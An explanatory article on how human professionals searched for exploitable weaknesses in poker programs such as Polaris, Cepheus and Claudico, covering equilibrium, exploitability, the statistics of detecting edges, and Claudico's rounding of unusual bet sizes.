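# How human players look for exploitable patterns in game-playing AI when information is hidden

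## What it takes to exploit a strategy when information is hidden

Chess, checkers and Go are perfect-information games, in which both players see the whole position at every move. Poker is an imperfect-information game because each player holds private cards. The video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II hide much of the map from each side, and the board game Stratego hides the ranks of the opponent's pieces. Researchers have built programs for all of these games and matched them against strong human players. The humans have looked for habits in the programs' play by betting odd amounts or trying strange openings, watching the response and comparing notes. A player exploits such a habit by giving up the strategy that would be soundest against an unknown opponent for one that earns more against this particular opponent.

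Hidden information changes which habits are worth finding. In *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (2018), Brown and Sandholm explained that a program for a perfect-information game can search for the best sequence of moves, while a poker program also has to balance its actions so that its bets do not give away its cards. Bluffing is necessary, but bluffing all the time is a mistake, so the value of a bluff depends on how often the player bluffs. Weaknesses in poker are therefore largely errors of frequency, such as bluffing too often or calling too rarely, and a single hand seldom reveals them.

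### Equilibrium and exploitability

Rock-paper-scissors shows this on a small scale. A player who always throws rock loses every time to an opponent who has noticed. A player can avoid this with a mixed strategy, which chooses among actions at random with set probabilities. If the player throws rock, paper and scissors with probability one third each, every reply breaks even on average. When both players do this, neither can gain by changing strategy alone. A set of strategies with that property, one per player, is called a Nash equilibrium.

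Suppose a player throws rock 40% of the time, and paper and scissors 30% each. The best response, the strategy that earns the most against a given fixed strategy, is to throw paper every time. Paper wins 40% of the throws and loses 30%, so at stakes of 1 it earns 0.1 per throw on average. Exploitability is how much more a strategy loses to a worst-case opponent than an exact equilibrium strategy would, so this player's exploitability is 0.1, compared with 1 for the player who always throws rock.

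Ordinary results can hide these numbers. *OpenHoldem* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2020) notes that in rock-paper-scissors, a player who always throws rock ties on average with a player who follows the equilibrium, even though always throwing rock is as weak as a strategy can be and the equilibrium is perfectly safe. A program may likewise have a good record against many opponents and still have a serious weakness that none of them tested.

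In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's winnings are the other's losses, an exact equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average, provided the players alternate seats to cancel any advantage the rules give one seat. The opponent's own equilibrium strategy is a best response to it, so any other strategy earns the opponent the same or less, and the equilibrium player the same or more. This holds even if the opponent knows every probability in the strategy, as long as the random draws stay secret. An opponent may find patterns in the equilibrium player's game, such as a fixed rate of bluffing, but cannot profit from them.

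The guarantee is weaker when the strategy is only approximately an equilibrium. Against an opponent who finds the best response, a strategy with exploitability ε can lose up to ε more per game than an equilibrium strategy would. Heads-up no-limit hold'em, a two-player form of poker, has about 10^161 decision points, too many to solve exactly, so programs have relied on an abstraction, a smaller version of the game with fewer bet sizes or grouped hands. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, therefore base their safety guarantee on the approximate strategy's worst possible payoff rather than the true value of the game. In full no-limit hold'em, nobody can compute that payoff exactly, because the calculation would have to cover the whole game. One practical method, which Li and colleagues call local best response, looks a single action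 ahead and gives only a lower bound on exploitability. A human opponent therefore faces a strategy that very probably has weaknesses, but even its designers do not know how large they are.

With three or more players, the guarantee fails even for exact equilibria. Brown and Sandholm illustrated this in their 2019 paper *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Every equilibrium spaces the players evenly, but there are infinitely many such arrangements. If each player works out an equilibrium alone and plays a part in it, they will probably not be evenly spaced, and someone will do badly despite having made no error. Brown and Sandholm therefore had to judge Pluribus, their six-player poker program, by its results in play.

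### The poker rules

In heads-up Texas hold'em, one player posts a forced bet called the big blind, and the other posts a small blind of half that size. Each player receives two private cards, and a round of betting follows. Three shared cards are then dealt face up, followed by a fourth and a fifth, called the river, with a round of betting after each deal. A player who faces a bet may fold and give up the pot, call by matching the bet, or raise. A player who faces no bet may check, which means passing without betting. If a player folds, the private cards stay secret. Otherwise, both players show their cards at the end and the better five-card hand wins. In no-limit play, a bet can be any amount from a set minimum up to all of a player's chips.

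Researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind won per hand, written mbb/game. Ten mbb/game equals one big blind per 100 hands. A player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb/game, the average of the two blinds.

### A one-bet river game

A very small poker game can show the logic of bluffing and calling. Ganzfried (2022) describes one in *Observable Perfect Equilibrium* and credits its solution to Ankenman and Chen. The pot holds 1 unit and all the shared cards are on the table. The bettor is equally likely to hold a winning or a losing hand and knows which. The caller has a middling hand that beats only the losing one. The bettor can check or bet x, and the caller can call or fold in response to a bet.

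Take the bettor's side, with a losing hand. If the caller calls with probability c, a bluff wins the pot of 1 with probability 1 − c and loses x with probability c. Its average profit is

(1 − c) − cx = 1 − c(1 + x).

Checking earns nothing, while a bluff makes money if c is below 1/(1 + x) and loses money if c is above it. If c equals 1/(1 + x), bluffing and checking earn the same.

The caller's problem is the mirror image. Let b be the share of bets that are bluffs. A call wins 1 + x against a bluff and loses x against a winner, which makes

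b(1 + x) − (1 − b)x = b(1 + 2x) − x

on average. This is zero when b = x/(1 + 2x). A bettor who bets every winner reaches that share by bluffing x/(1 + x) times as often as betting a winner.

| Bet size | Caller should call | Bluffs among all bets |
|---|---|---|
| Half the pot | 67% | 25% |
| The pot | 50% | 33% |
| Twice the pot | 33% | 40% |

The same proportions appear in a richer model by John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, in which each player receives a random number between 0 and 1 instead of a hand. According to *von Neumann and Newman Pokers with Finite Decks* (2024), when the bet is the size of the pot, the bettor's best plan is to bet with the highest two ninths of the numbers, bluff with the lowest ninth, and check with everything between. One bet in three is again a bluff.

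With a pot-sized bet and correct play on both sides, the caller calls 50% of the time and the bettor collects an average of 0.75 of the pot per hand. If the caller calls only 40% of the time, each bluff earns an average of 0.2 of the pot, so the bettor should bluff with every losing hand, which raises the average per hand to 0.80. If the caller calls 60% of the time, each bluff loses an average of 0.2, so the bettor should bet only winning hands, which also yields 0.80 per hand.

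The bettor has to change strategy to collect this money, because bluffing at the equilibrium rate makes calling and folding equally good and so earns 0.75 against either caller. The change is risky. If the bettor bluffs with every losing hand and the caller notices and starts calling every bet, the bettor's average falls to 0.50. A bettor who never bluffs also averages 0.50 once the caller folds to every bet. The exploiting bettor therefore risks 0.25 per hand to gain 0.05, and one hand against a caller who has adapted cancels the extra profit from five.

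### The cost of probing

A player loses nothing by recording what an opponent does while keeping to an equilibrium strategy, and can wait to depart from that strategy until the record shows a weakness. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023) adds a formal check: if the test finds that the opponent is following the equilibrium, the player does not try to exploit it. But watching reveals only how the opponent responds to situations that come up anyway. Players can learn how a program responds to an unusual bet only if somebody makes that bet.

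In the river game, the loss from probing can be calculated. If the pot is 1 unit and each player has 2 units, the correct bet is all 2, and a bet of 1 is a probe. Ganzfried shows that the caller can call the smaller bet at any rate between 1/2 and 2/3 and remain in equilibrium. He argues that 5/9 is the sensible rate against a player who has just made that bet. At that rate, a player who bets 1 loses one ninth of the pot compared with correct play, whether the hand is a winner or a loser. A bettor who discovers that the program calls the small bet 60% of the time, where the simple formula gives 50%, has found a real pattern but cannot profit from it.

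Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, measured what probing costs over a whole match. They used Leduc hold'em, a miniature poker game with one private card each and one shared card, in which a computer can calculate the exact value of every strategy. One of their programs played the equilibrium, probed a suspected weakness at a rate of one in ten, and switched to full exploitation only after the probes had won money. Over 800 hands it lost to three of 24 flawed opponents, by up to 0.068 chips per hand in a game with a one-chip ante. It lost because its probes never confirmed these opponents' weaknesses, and it kept losing chips on the probes.

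Another opponent set a trap. It deviated strongly from the equilibrium, waited for the other program to adjust, and then played the best response to the adjustment. An exploiter with no limit on its own exploitability lost an average of 1.25 chips per hand, while one that checked each new strategy against a worst-case opponent before using it lost 0.009. Limiting risk can still leave room for profit. Against one of the flawed opponents, a strategy halfway between equilibrium and full exploitation captured 46% of the available gain with 6% of the exploitability. In the river game, however, a milder departure from equilibrium reduces gain and risk in the same proportion.

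How much a human risks by probing a program for weaknesses depends largely on whether the program adapts. A program that plays one fixed strategy cannot lay a trap or change its play to exploit a human who has drifted far from sound play. It gains only what its strategy already earns against the human's mistakes, so the human loses little beyond the direct losses from each probe.

### How many hands it takes

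Luck adds a further cost, in time. The average result over n hands has a standard error of s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of a single hand. By the usual 95% criterion, an average result differs from zero only if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors away. Solving for n gives

n = (1.96 × standard deviation / edge)².

If the standard deviation is 10 big blinds per hand and the edge is 0.05 big blinds per hand (50 mbb/game), the formula gives (1.96 × 10 / 0.05)², or about 154,000 hands. Halving the edge quadruples this to about 615,000.

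The assumed standard deviation is somewhat low. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) reports about 13 big blinds per hand, measured over a million hands that a no-limit program played against itself. The paper also discusses the 2015 match between four professionals and the program Claudico, later known for the irregular bets the humans used to attack it. Claudico lost by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands over 80,000 hands, which professionals consider a huge margin, yet the result was only borderline statistically significant. With a standard deviation of 13 and an edge of 0.09 big blinds per hand, the formula gives almost exactly 80,000 hands. The agreement is partly luck, because the players and conditions differed, but the order of magnitude is right.

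A player looking for a pattern can do better by counting actions than by counting money. By the same formula, with a standard deviation of about 0.5 and a difference of 0.1, telling a calling rate of 40% from one of 50% takes only 96 observations. But if the situation arises once in 200 hands, collecting those observations takes about 19,000 hands.

Even 96 is too low unless the player knew beforehand which frequency to check, because somebody who looks through dozens of frequencies will find a few that seem odd by chance. Li and Huang guard against this with a method that tracks 30 frequencies at once, allows for repeated looks at the data, and ignores small deviations. As a result, it needs on the order of 1,000 observations to establish that an opponent takes an action 28% of the time where the equilibrium frequency is 10%, but 800 hands supply only tens of observations for each type of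 situation. When tested on twelve opponents with small errors spread over the whole game, the method found enough evidence to act against one after 800 hands, five after 2,400 and seven after 5,000.

Even large errors are hard to exploit if they occur only in rare situations. In a bigger version of Leduc, Li and Huang tested three opponents that played perfectly except for isolated blunders, worth at least 1.3 chips per hand to anyone who knew of them. Their program gained nothing in 800 hands because the situations where the blunders occurred hardly ever came up. Humans have an advantage here because they can use their knowledge of the game, or of how such programs work, to guess where a weakness should be and steer towards it. Brown and Sandholm acknowledge in their multiplayer paper that, outside small games, programs' existing techniques for exploiting opponents need too many samples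 to compete with human ability.

### Taking out the luck

Duplicate play is the simplest way to reduce the effect of luck. The organisers deal the same cards twice with the sides swapped, so whoever held the two aces the first time faces them the second time, and luck largely cancels. A person would recognise a repeated deal, so a match against humans needs a second human to play the swapped side. Some luck remains because the two humans may play the hand differently and the program may make different random choices.

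AIVAT, the method that gave Burch and colleagues their title, removes more luck by correcting each hand separately. It begins with a rough estimate of what every situation is worth. Each time chance intervenes, it subtracts the difference between the value after the card that came and the average value over all the cards that could have come:

corrected result = chips won − (value after the actual card − average value over possible cards).

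The correction removes the advantage of being dealt aces from a player's result. Because the odds of the deck are known, the correction averages zero over many hands, so it favours neither side. AIVAT applies the same correction to the random choices of any player whose strategy the evaluator knows, usually the program. It also averages over all the private cards the program could have held while betting the same way. This works because the opponent could not see those cards and would have acted the same way whichever ones the program held.

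In the self-play test, Burch and colleagues reduced the standard deviation from about 13 big blinds to about 4. The number of hands required varies with the square of the standard deviation, so it falls by more than a factor of ten, from 154,000 in the earlier example to about 15,000. A poor estimate of what situations are worth makes this reduction smaller but doesn't bias the result.

That protection holds only if the evaluator fixes the value estimates before seeing the data, as Kim and Sandholm (2026) showed in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*. Using 10,000 hands from the Pluribus experiment, they tuned the estimates afterwards to make the variance as small as possible. Every player then appeared to be winning more than 2,000 mbb/game, which is impossible because one player's winnings are another's losses. By tuning the estimates differently,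 they could make any given player appear to have won or lost. They also propose weighting hands by how reliable the estimates are, which reduced the number of hands needed by up to 43% but may introduce some bias.

AIVAT helps the people who run a match decide who played better. It does little for the human players, who don't have the program's strategy and so can't make the corrections. They benefit more from seeing the program's hidden cards after each hand. Under normal rules, a player who folds to a bet doesn't find out whether it was a bluff. In the river game with pot-sized bets, a player who calls half the time therefore learns this for only half the bets. If the organisers disclose the cards after every hand, the player learns it for every bet and can estimate the bluffing rate in half as many hands. With bets of twice the pot, where correct play is to call one bet in three, the player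 needs only a third as many hands. Disclosure also removes the need to guess which cards went with which action. When Li and Huang's program has only the betting data from Leduc, it has to spread each action over the cards the opponent might have held, which introduces error. Their tests on Liar's Dice avoid this error because the players reveal their dice.

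## Limit hold'em, 2007 to 2015: fixed bet sizes and a vanishing margin

Limit hold'em fixes every bet and raise at one big blind in the first two betting rounds and two big blinds in the last two, and it caps the number of raises in each round. A human testing a program therefore cannot use unusual bet sizes, and can vary only when to bet, raise, call or fold.

Fixed bet sizes also make the game far smaller than no-limit, but computers still could not solve it in 2007. Programs instead used abstractions that grouped similar hands together. They had to play every hand in a group the same way, which was a likely source of weaknesses.

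### Vancouver, 2007

The University of Alberta's poker researchers called their set of limit programs Polaris. In July 2007 Polaris played Phil Laak, a well-known professional, and Ali Eslami, a former computer consultant turned poker player. *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, 2007) describes the match from the developers' side. The match consisted of four 500-hand sessions of duplicate play, with the two humans in separate rooms. A margin of 25 big blinds or less counted as a draw. Each Polaris strategy had a nickname, which the players heard before a session, but the developers did not have to explain how the strategy worked.

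The first session used Mr Pink, an approximate equilibrium strategy that sorted hands into 12 groups in each round. Eslami wondered aloud whether the program was learning from his play. It was not, but the answer affected how freely he could experiment. Johanson concluded that the mere possibility that it was learning helped the program.

For the evening session the developers switched to Mr Orange. They had trained it with a small bonus added to the winner's payoff, so it bet more often in marginal situations. This made the pots bigger, and the players had to risk more money to probe its strategy. Laak said afterwards that it played like "a crazed, cocaine-driven maniac with an ax". Both players correctly thought it too aggressive, but excess aggression loses little money. Within its own abstraction, Mr Orange's exploitability was only 35 mbb/game.

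According to Wise's ESPN article *Representing mankind*, the two men spent hours that night going through the hand logs. Eslami slowed down the next day and deliberated over every move. *Laak, Eslami conquer pokerbot* (Polson, 2007) reports that he told the audience during the last session that he had stopped bluffing with low connected cards such as 3-4 and 4-5, and was pressing harder than usual in situations involving a king and a low card, where he sensed a slight weakness. Dropping the bluffs mainly fixed a fault in his own game, and Eslami said the pair had learned from the program rather than learned how to play it. The bets with the king were an attempt to exploit the program. A program that groups hands could plausibly have such a weakness, but a 500-hand session offers too few of these situations to confirm it.

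The humans won the match by winning the last two sessions. Their overall profit was $395, or 39.5 big blinds over nearly 4,000 hands, which is about 10 mbb/game. The University of Alberta's *The First Man-Machine Poker Championship* points out that one or two hands could account for that profit.

In his doctoral thesis, *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies*, Johanson (2016) reanalysed the match using a method similar to AIVAT to reduce the effect of luck. The table gives the results in mbb/game, where positive numbers favour Polaris.

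| Session | Strategy | What the players knew | Actual result | Luck-reduced estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mr Pink | Nickname only | +7 | +47 |
| 2 | Mr Orange | A different strategy from session 1 | +91 | +62 |
| 3 | Several, with switching | The program would adapt | −82 | +32 |
| 4 | Mr Pink | Same strategy as session 1 | −57 | +65 |

The estimates put Polaris ahead in all four sessions, and only the one for session 3 is not statistically significant. Mr Pink is the best test of what the humans had learned, because they played it both before and after their night of study. If they had found a way to exploit it, its estimate should have fallen. Instead, the estimate rose from 47 to 65, a change smaller than its standard error. The humans' better results in session 4 were therefore probably luck.

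### Switching between strategies

In session 3, Polaris used a team of three strategies against each human and chose among them with an algorithm called UCB1. UCB1 selects the strategy with the highest score, which is the strategy's average result so far plus a bonus that shrinks as it gets more use. The bonus ensures that every strategy is tried before the algorithm settles on the most profitable one.

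In tests against other programs, Johanson found that a team of best responses, each aimed at one particular opponent, did poorly against most opponents because it lost so much while the algorithm tried out the wrong members. A team of counter-strategies that gave up some profit to limit their worst-case losses was safer. Two of the three strategies that Laak faced were of this second type.

Because of a programming error, Polaris learned and changed strategy only after hands in which both players showed their cards, so it could keep playing a poor strategy through a run of folds. Wise reports that a fault in how Polaris selected strategies made it easier for Laak to read, but Wise places the fault in the final session, when, according to Johanson, Polaris used only Mr Pink. Laak's half of session 3 is the only one of the eight individual contests in which the human came out ahead on the luck-reduced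 estimate, by 76 mbb/game. Laak may have exploited the faulty switching, but one such result in eight could also be chance.

The July 2008 rematch consisted of six duplicate matches of 500 hands each, two online and four in Las Vegas. Polaris faced seven professionals, including Matt Hawrilenko, whom many other professionals considered the best limit player in the world. The University of Alberta's *The Second Man-Machine Poker Competition* lists three wins for Polaris, two losses and a draw. Polaris finished 195 big blinds ahead over 6,000 hands, or 32.5 mbb/game, but no single match result was statistically significant on chips alone. Johanson was able to reanalyse five of the six matches and estimated that Polaris outplayed its opponents in four, three of them by a statistically significant margin.

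This version of Polaris had five strategies: an approximate equilibrium and four that played more aggressively, each in a different way. It could learn about all five from every hand, whichever one it was playing. After a hand, it calculated how likely each strategy would have been to make the same bets with each pair of cards it could have held, and used those probabilities to weight the result. In the simplest case, if the strategy called Mr Orange would have made a sequence of bets twice as often as the strategy in play, the result counted double in Mr Orange's estimate. Polaris could therefore identify a promising strategy without first playing it for many hands.

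Switching strategies made it harder for the professionals to pool what they learned. Michael Bowling, who led the Alberta group, explained in the University of Alberta's *The Second Man-Machine* (2008) that players could watch one match, form an idea of how Polaris played, and then face a completely different strategy. The changes also made it harder to adjust within a session, according to *Polaris 2.0 Defeats Stoxpoker Team in Man-Machine Poker Championship Rematch* (Harris, 2008).

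The one-bet river game illustrates the difficulty. Suppose 25% of one strategy's pot-sized bets are bluffs, and about 42% of another's. Calling loses a quarter of the pot on average against the first strategy and gains a quarter against the second, so a human who knew which was betting could exploit either. But if each makes half the bets and the human cannot tell them apart, one bet in three is a bluff. This is the equilibrium share, so every calling rate does equally well. Laak and Eslami foresaw this in 2007, when they told the developers that a team of Mr Pink and a slightly calmer Mr Orange would be hard to beat because they would not know whether a bet came from aggression or from a strong hand.

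The errors cancel only if they point in opposite directions. Four of Polaris's five strategies in 2008 leaned towards aggression, so a human could in principle have profited from that general tendency without knowing which strategy Polaris was using. Keeping this up would have been hard once Polaris switched strategies in response.

A player's own results were a poor guide to whether such an adjustment was working. In the third Las Vegas match, Mark Newhouse won 251.5 big blinds in 500 hands and might have thought he had found a way to beat Polaris. But IJay Palansky, who played the other side of the same deals, lost 307.5. After correcting for luck, Johanson estimated that Polaris had played slightly better than Newhouse, though the difference was well within the margin of error.

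### A large weakness that nobody found

During these matches, nobody knew how exploitable Polaris was. A faster way to calculate best responses to limit programs arrived in 2011. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) gives exploitabilities of 276 mbb/game for the 2007 Polaris and 235 for the 2008 version. A player who knew the best response to the 2007 strategy would have won more than a quarter of a big blind per hand. With a standard deviation of 5 big blinds, the sample-size formula shows that a win of that size would become significant after about 1,300 hands, even without duplicate play. Luck alone would not have hidden such an edge for long, so the humans had not found the counter-strategy.

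Finding a best response by observation would have been extremely hard for a human, because it depends on the program's probabilities throughout the game, including in situations that might never come up in 500 hands. Sound play alone wins little of the available profit. Cepheus, a later Alberta program that plays almost exactly an equilibrium, won only 26 mbb/game from the 2007 Polaris and 22 from the 2008 version, less than a tenth of what a best response would earn.

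### Cepheus and a lifetime of play

Bowling, Burch and colleagues announced Cepheus in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved*, published in *Science* in January 2015. Two-player limit hold'em has about 3.19 × 10^14 decision points, or 1.38 × 10^13 after merging those that differ only by symmetry, such as a swap of suits. The Alberta group now had the computing power and methods to work on all of them without grouping different hands together.

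The algorithm learned by self-play. At every decision point, it kept a running total of regret for each action, meaning how much more that action would have earned than the strategy's actual play. It then chose actions in proportion to their positive regret. In an older version of the method, the totals could fall far below zero, so an action that had looked bad for a long time took many rounds to recover. The new version, CFR+, reset negative totals to zero, so it brought an action back as soon as it proved useful. After 1,579 passes through the game, which took 68.5 days on 200 computers, the resulting strategy had an exploitability of 0.986 mbb/game.

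Cepheus has obvious habits. As dealer, it opens with a call only 0.06% of the time and almost never makes the last permitted raise in the first round, even with a pair of aces. A human could learn these patterns easily, but even a perfect response to every flaw in the strategy would earn less than one big blind per 1,000 hands.

The group chose a target of 1 mbb/game by asking what a person could detect in a lifetime. They imagined somebody who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years, and always uses the best response to Cepheus without making a mistake:

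200 × 12 × 365 × 70 = 61,320,000 hands.

With a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds per hand, the margin of error on the average result is

1.64 × 5 / √61,320,000 ≈ 0.00105 big blinds, or 1.05 mbb/game.

The multiplier is 1.64 instead of the usual 1.96 because the test checks only whether the player is winning, so the whole 5% allowance for error goes on one side. Cepheus's exploitability is just below the margin, so Bowling and colleagues called the game "essentially weakly solved".

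A profitable counter-strategy to Cepheus does exist. The researchers calculated the best response to Cepheus across the whole game and found that it wins an average of 0.986 mbb/game. Over the imagined lifetime, that response would earn about 60,000 big blinds on average, with a standard deviation of about 39,000, so even a player who used it perfectly would have roughly a 6% chance of finishing behind. In the University of Alberta's *Poker playing program knows when to fold em* (2015), Bowling said such players "still cannot be certain they are actually winning".

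The argument does show that a human could not count on confirming the profit from the chips won and lost. The exploitability is so close to the margin of error that a perfect exploiter would have about a 46% chance of passing the significance test after 70 years of play. Raising that chance to 95% would take about four and a half such lifetimes. Duplicate play, in which two players take opposite sides of the same deals, would make confirmation much more likely because it reduces the standard deviation to about 1.8 big blinds, according to Johanson. Two perfect exploiters playing this way for a lifetime could expect a profit more than four standard errors above zero.

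No human could play the best response to Cepheus accurately enough to profit from it. Mistakes costing a total of one big blind every 1,000 hands would wipe out the profit, and the best response covers far more situations than anyone could memorise. This is true even though the Alberta group put Cepheus online and let visitors inspect its strategy at any point in the game, which gave them much more information than Laak and Eslami had about Polaris.

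Over two years, visitors using 39,564 usernames played about 3.56 million hands against Cepheus and lost an average of 170 mbb/game. Most were casual players. To see how the better players did, Bowling and colleagues took the 821 usernames with at least 500 hands, ranked them on half of their hands and measured their results on the other half, so that luck in the ranking hands would not distort the results. The top fifth still lost 87 mbb/game. The figures do not show how a specialist such as Hawrilenko would have done, because the website did not record who was a professional.

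## Claudico, 2015: irregular bets against a program that rounded them

In no-limit hold'em, a human testing a program can also vary the size of the bets. In 2015, the Carnegie Mellon University program Claudico played four professionals under rules that allowed the first raise of a hand to be any whole number of chips from 200 to 20,000. No program of the time could prepare for every amount, so Claudico computed its strategy for a few sizes in advance and rounded all other bets to one of them. The professionals found that odd bet sizes could cause it to make mistakes that lost many chips.

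### The match

Doug Polk, Dong Kim, Bjorn Li and Jason Les, all specialists in two-player no-limit hold'em, each played 20,000 hands against Claudico at the Rivers Casino in Pittsburgh between 24 April and 8 May. The big blind was 100 chips, and both sides started every hand with 20,000. The organisers used duplicate play, pairing Polk with Les and Kim with Li and seating the members of each pair in different rooms. *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (Ganzfried, 2015) is the main account from the developers' side; Ganzfried built Claudico with Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm.

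The players competed for $100,000 in prizes from the casino and Microsoft Research; the chips themselves had no cash value. Each player received at least $10,000, and the organisers divided the other $60,000 according to how far each player finished ahead of the lowest-placed human. A player who shared a discovery therefore risked reducing his own prize.

The four shared what they found anyway. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Artificial intelligence bot vs. the poker pros*, they played from 11 a.m. to 10 p.m. and on many nights stayed up for several more hours, going through the day's hands to look for weaknesses. *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest* (Spice and Watts, 2015) mentions that the professionals had been able to watch Tartanian7, an earlier version of the program, before the match. Spectators also helped by picking out several of Claudico's worst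 hands in a thread on the Two Plus Two poker forum.

The players also knew that Claudico was not learning from them. Les told Card Player that they did not have to worry about it adjusting to a repeated trick. Eslami had no such assurance against Polaris in 2007. Claudico's strategy did change during the match, because a supercomputer kept refining it and the developers tried out different components, but it did not adapt automatically to any particular opponent's play.

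### A win or a statistical tie

The humans finished 732,713 chips ahead, or 9.16 big blinds per 100 hands. The table groups the results by duplicate pair.

| Pair | Individual results (chips) | Combined | Big blinds per 100 hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Kim | +529,033 and +70,491 | +599,524 | +15.0 |
| Polk and Les | +213,671 and −80,482 | +133,189 | +3.3 |

Les was the only human to finish behind, but he held the cards that Claudico held against Polk, so his loss does not show that he played worse than the program.

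The university and the casino announced a "statistical tie". According to Crowe (2015), in *Humans Cruise to $732,713 Win Over Poker AI*, Sandholm argued that the humans' lead was less than half of 1% of the $170 million in virtual money bet during the match. That percentage is a poor measure because the total amount bet depends on the size of the pots, and a tiny share of it can still be a reliable profit.

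The better argument for a tie is that the result, as Ganzfried reports, was significant at the 90% level but not at the 95% level. If he used the usual two-sided test, the standard error was between 4.7 and 5.6 big blinds per 100 hands, and the 95% range for the humans' true advantage runs from zero or slightly below it up to 18 or 20. The two sides could therefore have been nearly equal, but the humans' true advantage could also have been twice the one observed. At the same win rate, the result would have passed the 95% test after at most about 114,000 hands. Sandholm said the organisers had stopped at 80,000 partly because people could barely play more in two weeks.

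Polk rejected the word "tie" and said the humans had the edge. He told the Los Angeles Times that the developers would not have called it a tie if they had been ahead. He also thought winning nine of the 13 full days was a good record. But a fair coin gives nine or more heads in 13 tosses about 13% of the time, so the daily count adds little evidence beyond the chip total. Ganzfried himself called the match "a relatively decisive win for the humans". For comparison, he notes that Kim had beaten another specialist, Nick Frame, by 13.9 big blinds per 100 hands over 15,000 hands.

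The humans were probably the better side. If the two sides had been equal, one of them would have won by at least this much between 5% and 10% of the time. But the chip total cannot show how the humans won, or whether any particular trick made money. The evidence for that comes from the players' accounts and from individual hands.

### Limps and oversized bets

Claudico is Latin for "I limp", and limping in poker means calling the big blind instead of raising when first to act. Claudico limped with close to 10% of its hands, though strategy books treat limping as a beginner's mistake. The professionals noticed at once. Les later said in Business Insider's *Poker players are getting much better thanks to AI* that it limped with too many bad hands, which revealed when it was weak.

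They would have had plenty of examples. PBS's *Carnegie Mellon wagers computer can take top poker players* lists a schedule of 1,500 hands per player per day, or 6,000 for the team. Claudico acted first in half of those, so a limping rate of 10% would have produced about 300 limps a day. Even if the players saw its cards after only a third of those limps, the team would have collected in one day the hundred or so observations needed to detect a ten-point difference in a frequency. A single player would have needed four days. Players would naturally use such a pattern by raising more often after a limp, because a weak hand often has to fold.

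It is less clear that this earned the humans much. Ganzfried writes, based on the human players' own analysis, that Claudico seems to have made an overall profit on the hands it limped. *Poker Pros School Computer on No-Limit Texas Hold'em* (2015) likewise reports, from a first look at the results, that the humans had not seriously exploited the limps. Both accounts can be true along with Les's, because a limp can make money and still make less than it would have with a stronger mix of hands. But limping wasn't necessarily one of Claudico's costly weaknesses just because the players found it easy to spot.

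Claudico itself sometimes bet a tenth of the pot or ten times the pot, whereas humans usually bet between half the pot and the whole pot. A human who makes huge bets tends to make them mostly with bluffs or mostly with strong hands, and an opponent can learn which. Claudico mixed bluffs and strong hands at every bet size. It also checked with very strong hands that a professional would nearly always bet. Les told Card Player that as a result "you couldn't put Claudico on a hand", meaning that opponents could not narrow down its cards from its actions.

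The flaw in Claudico's huge bets was its choice of hands to bluff with. In one hand it bet about 19,000 chips into a pot of around 1,700 with a very weak hand. The shared cards included three spades, but Claudico held none. By the formula for the one-bet river game, a player facing a bet of eleven times the pot should call only about 8% of the time, which here means only with the very best hands, such as a high flush. A bluffer who holds a spade makes those hands less likely, because the opponent cannot hold the same card, an effect poker players call card removal. Before computing its strategy for the last betting round, Claudico grouped hands by their chance of winning, so it treated a worthless hand with a spade the same as one without.

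Polk considered this a significant weakness. The developers had reached the same conclusion partway through the match and removed the largest bets. Kim later told Ganzfried that, by the humans' own count, Claudico had been making a profit on those bets. The count does not prove that the bets were sound, because a few enormous pots can easily distort the total, but it suggests that the professionals had not yet found a way to exploit a flaw that both sides recognized.

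### How Claudico handled a bet it had not studied

Les told Card Player about a more productive approach. Once the team had discovered which bet sizes the program handled badly, he said, their style "got really crazy", with "weird bet sizes all over the place". The program had trouble with these bets because of how its developers had reduced the game to a manageable size.

Claudico's developers first built an abstraction of the game. Like the early limit programs, Claudico grouped similar hands, but only after the first betting round. *LIFE is NOT Chess*, an article from the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center, gives the example of treating two jacks like two queens. Because this was no-limit hold'em, the developers also had to restrict bets to a short list of sizes for each situation, ranging from a tenth of the pot in some situations up to all of a player's chips.

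Next, they computed an approximate equilibrium for the smaller game, using a form of the regret-based self-play that the Alberta group used for Cepheus. This took several months on 961 processor cores. During play, Claudico looked up the current situation in the stored strategy and chose an action at random according to the probabilities listed there.

The lookup fails when the opponent makes a bet that is not on the list. Researchers call such a bet an off-tree action because the smaller game's tree of possible moves has no branch for it. The program then needs a rule for action translation, which treats the bet as a nearby size on the list. For example, if the list contains half the pot and the whole pot, the program can treat a bet of three quarters of the pot as either one.

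The simplest rule rounds a bet to the closest size the program has studied. Schnizlein, Bowling and Szafron showed in *Probabilistic State Translation in Extensive Games with Large Action Sets* that opponents can exploit this rule. They measured closeness by ratio, which puts the border between two sizes at the square root of their product. If a program has studied bets of 100 and 900 chips, the border is √(100 × 900) = 300, so a bet of 299 gets the same response as a bet of 100. An opponent who knows this can bet 299 with good hands and a much smaller amount with bad ones, and the program will respond to both in the same way.

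This weakness is much easier to find than a wrong bluffing frequency. The opponent only has to learn which bets the program treats alike, and can choose the bet size freely instead of waiting for a rare situation. Schnizlein and colleagues developed a method that could accurately estimate a program's rounding borders within 100 hands.

To measure how much a program could lose by rounding bets, researchers wrote a simple opponent that ignored its cards. It checked or called until the first three shared cards were dealt, then folded if the program bet. Otherwise, it made the largest bet that the program would still round to the size of the pot, and after the next card it made the smallest bet that the program would round to all-in. The program therefore greatly underestimated the pot and folded too often. Over ten million hands, the simple opponent won an average of 13.5 big blinds per hand,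 18 times what a player loses by folding every hand. Each player in this test had 500 big blinds, more than in the Claudico match, which left more room to exploit the rounding.

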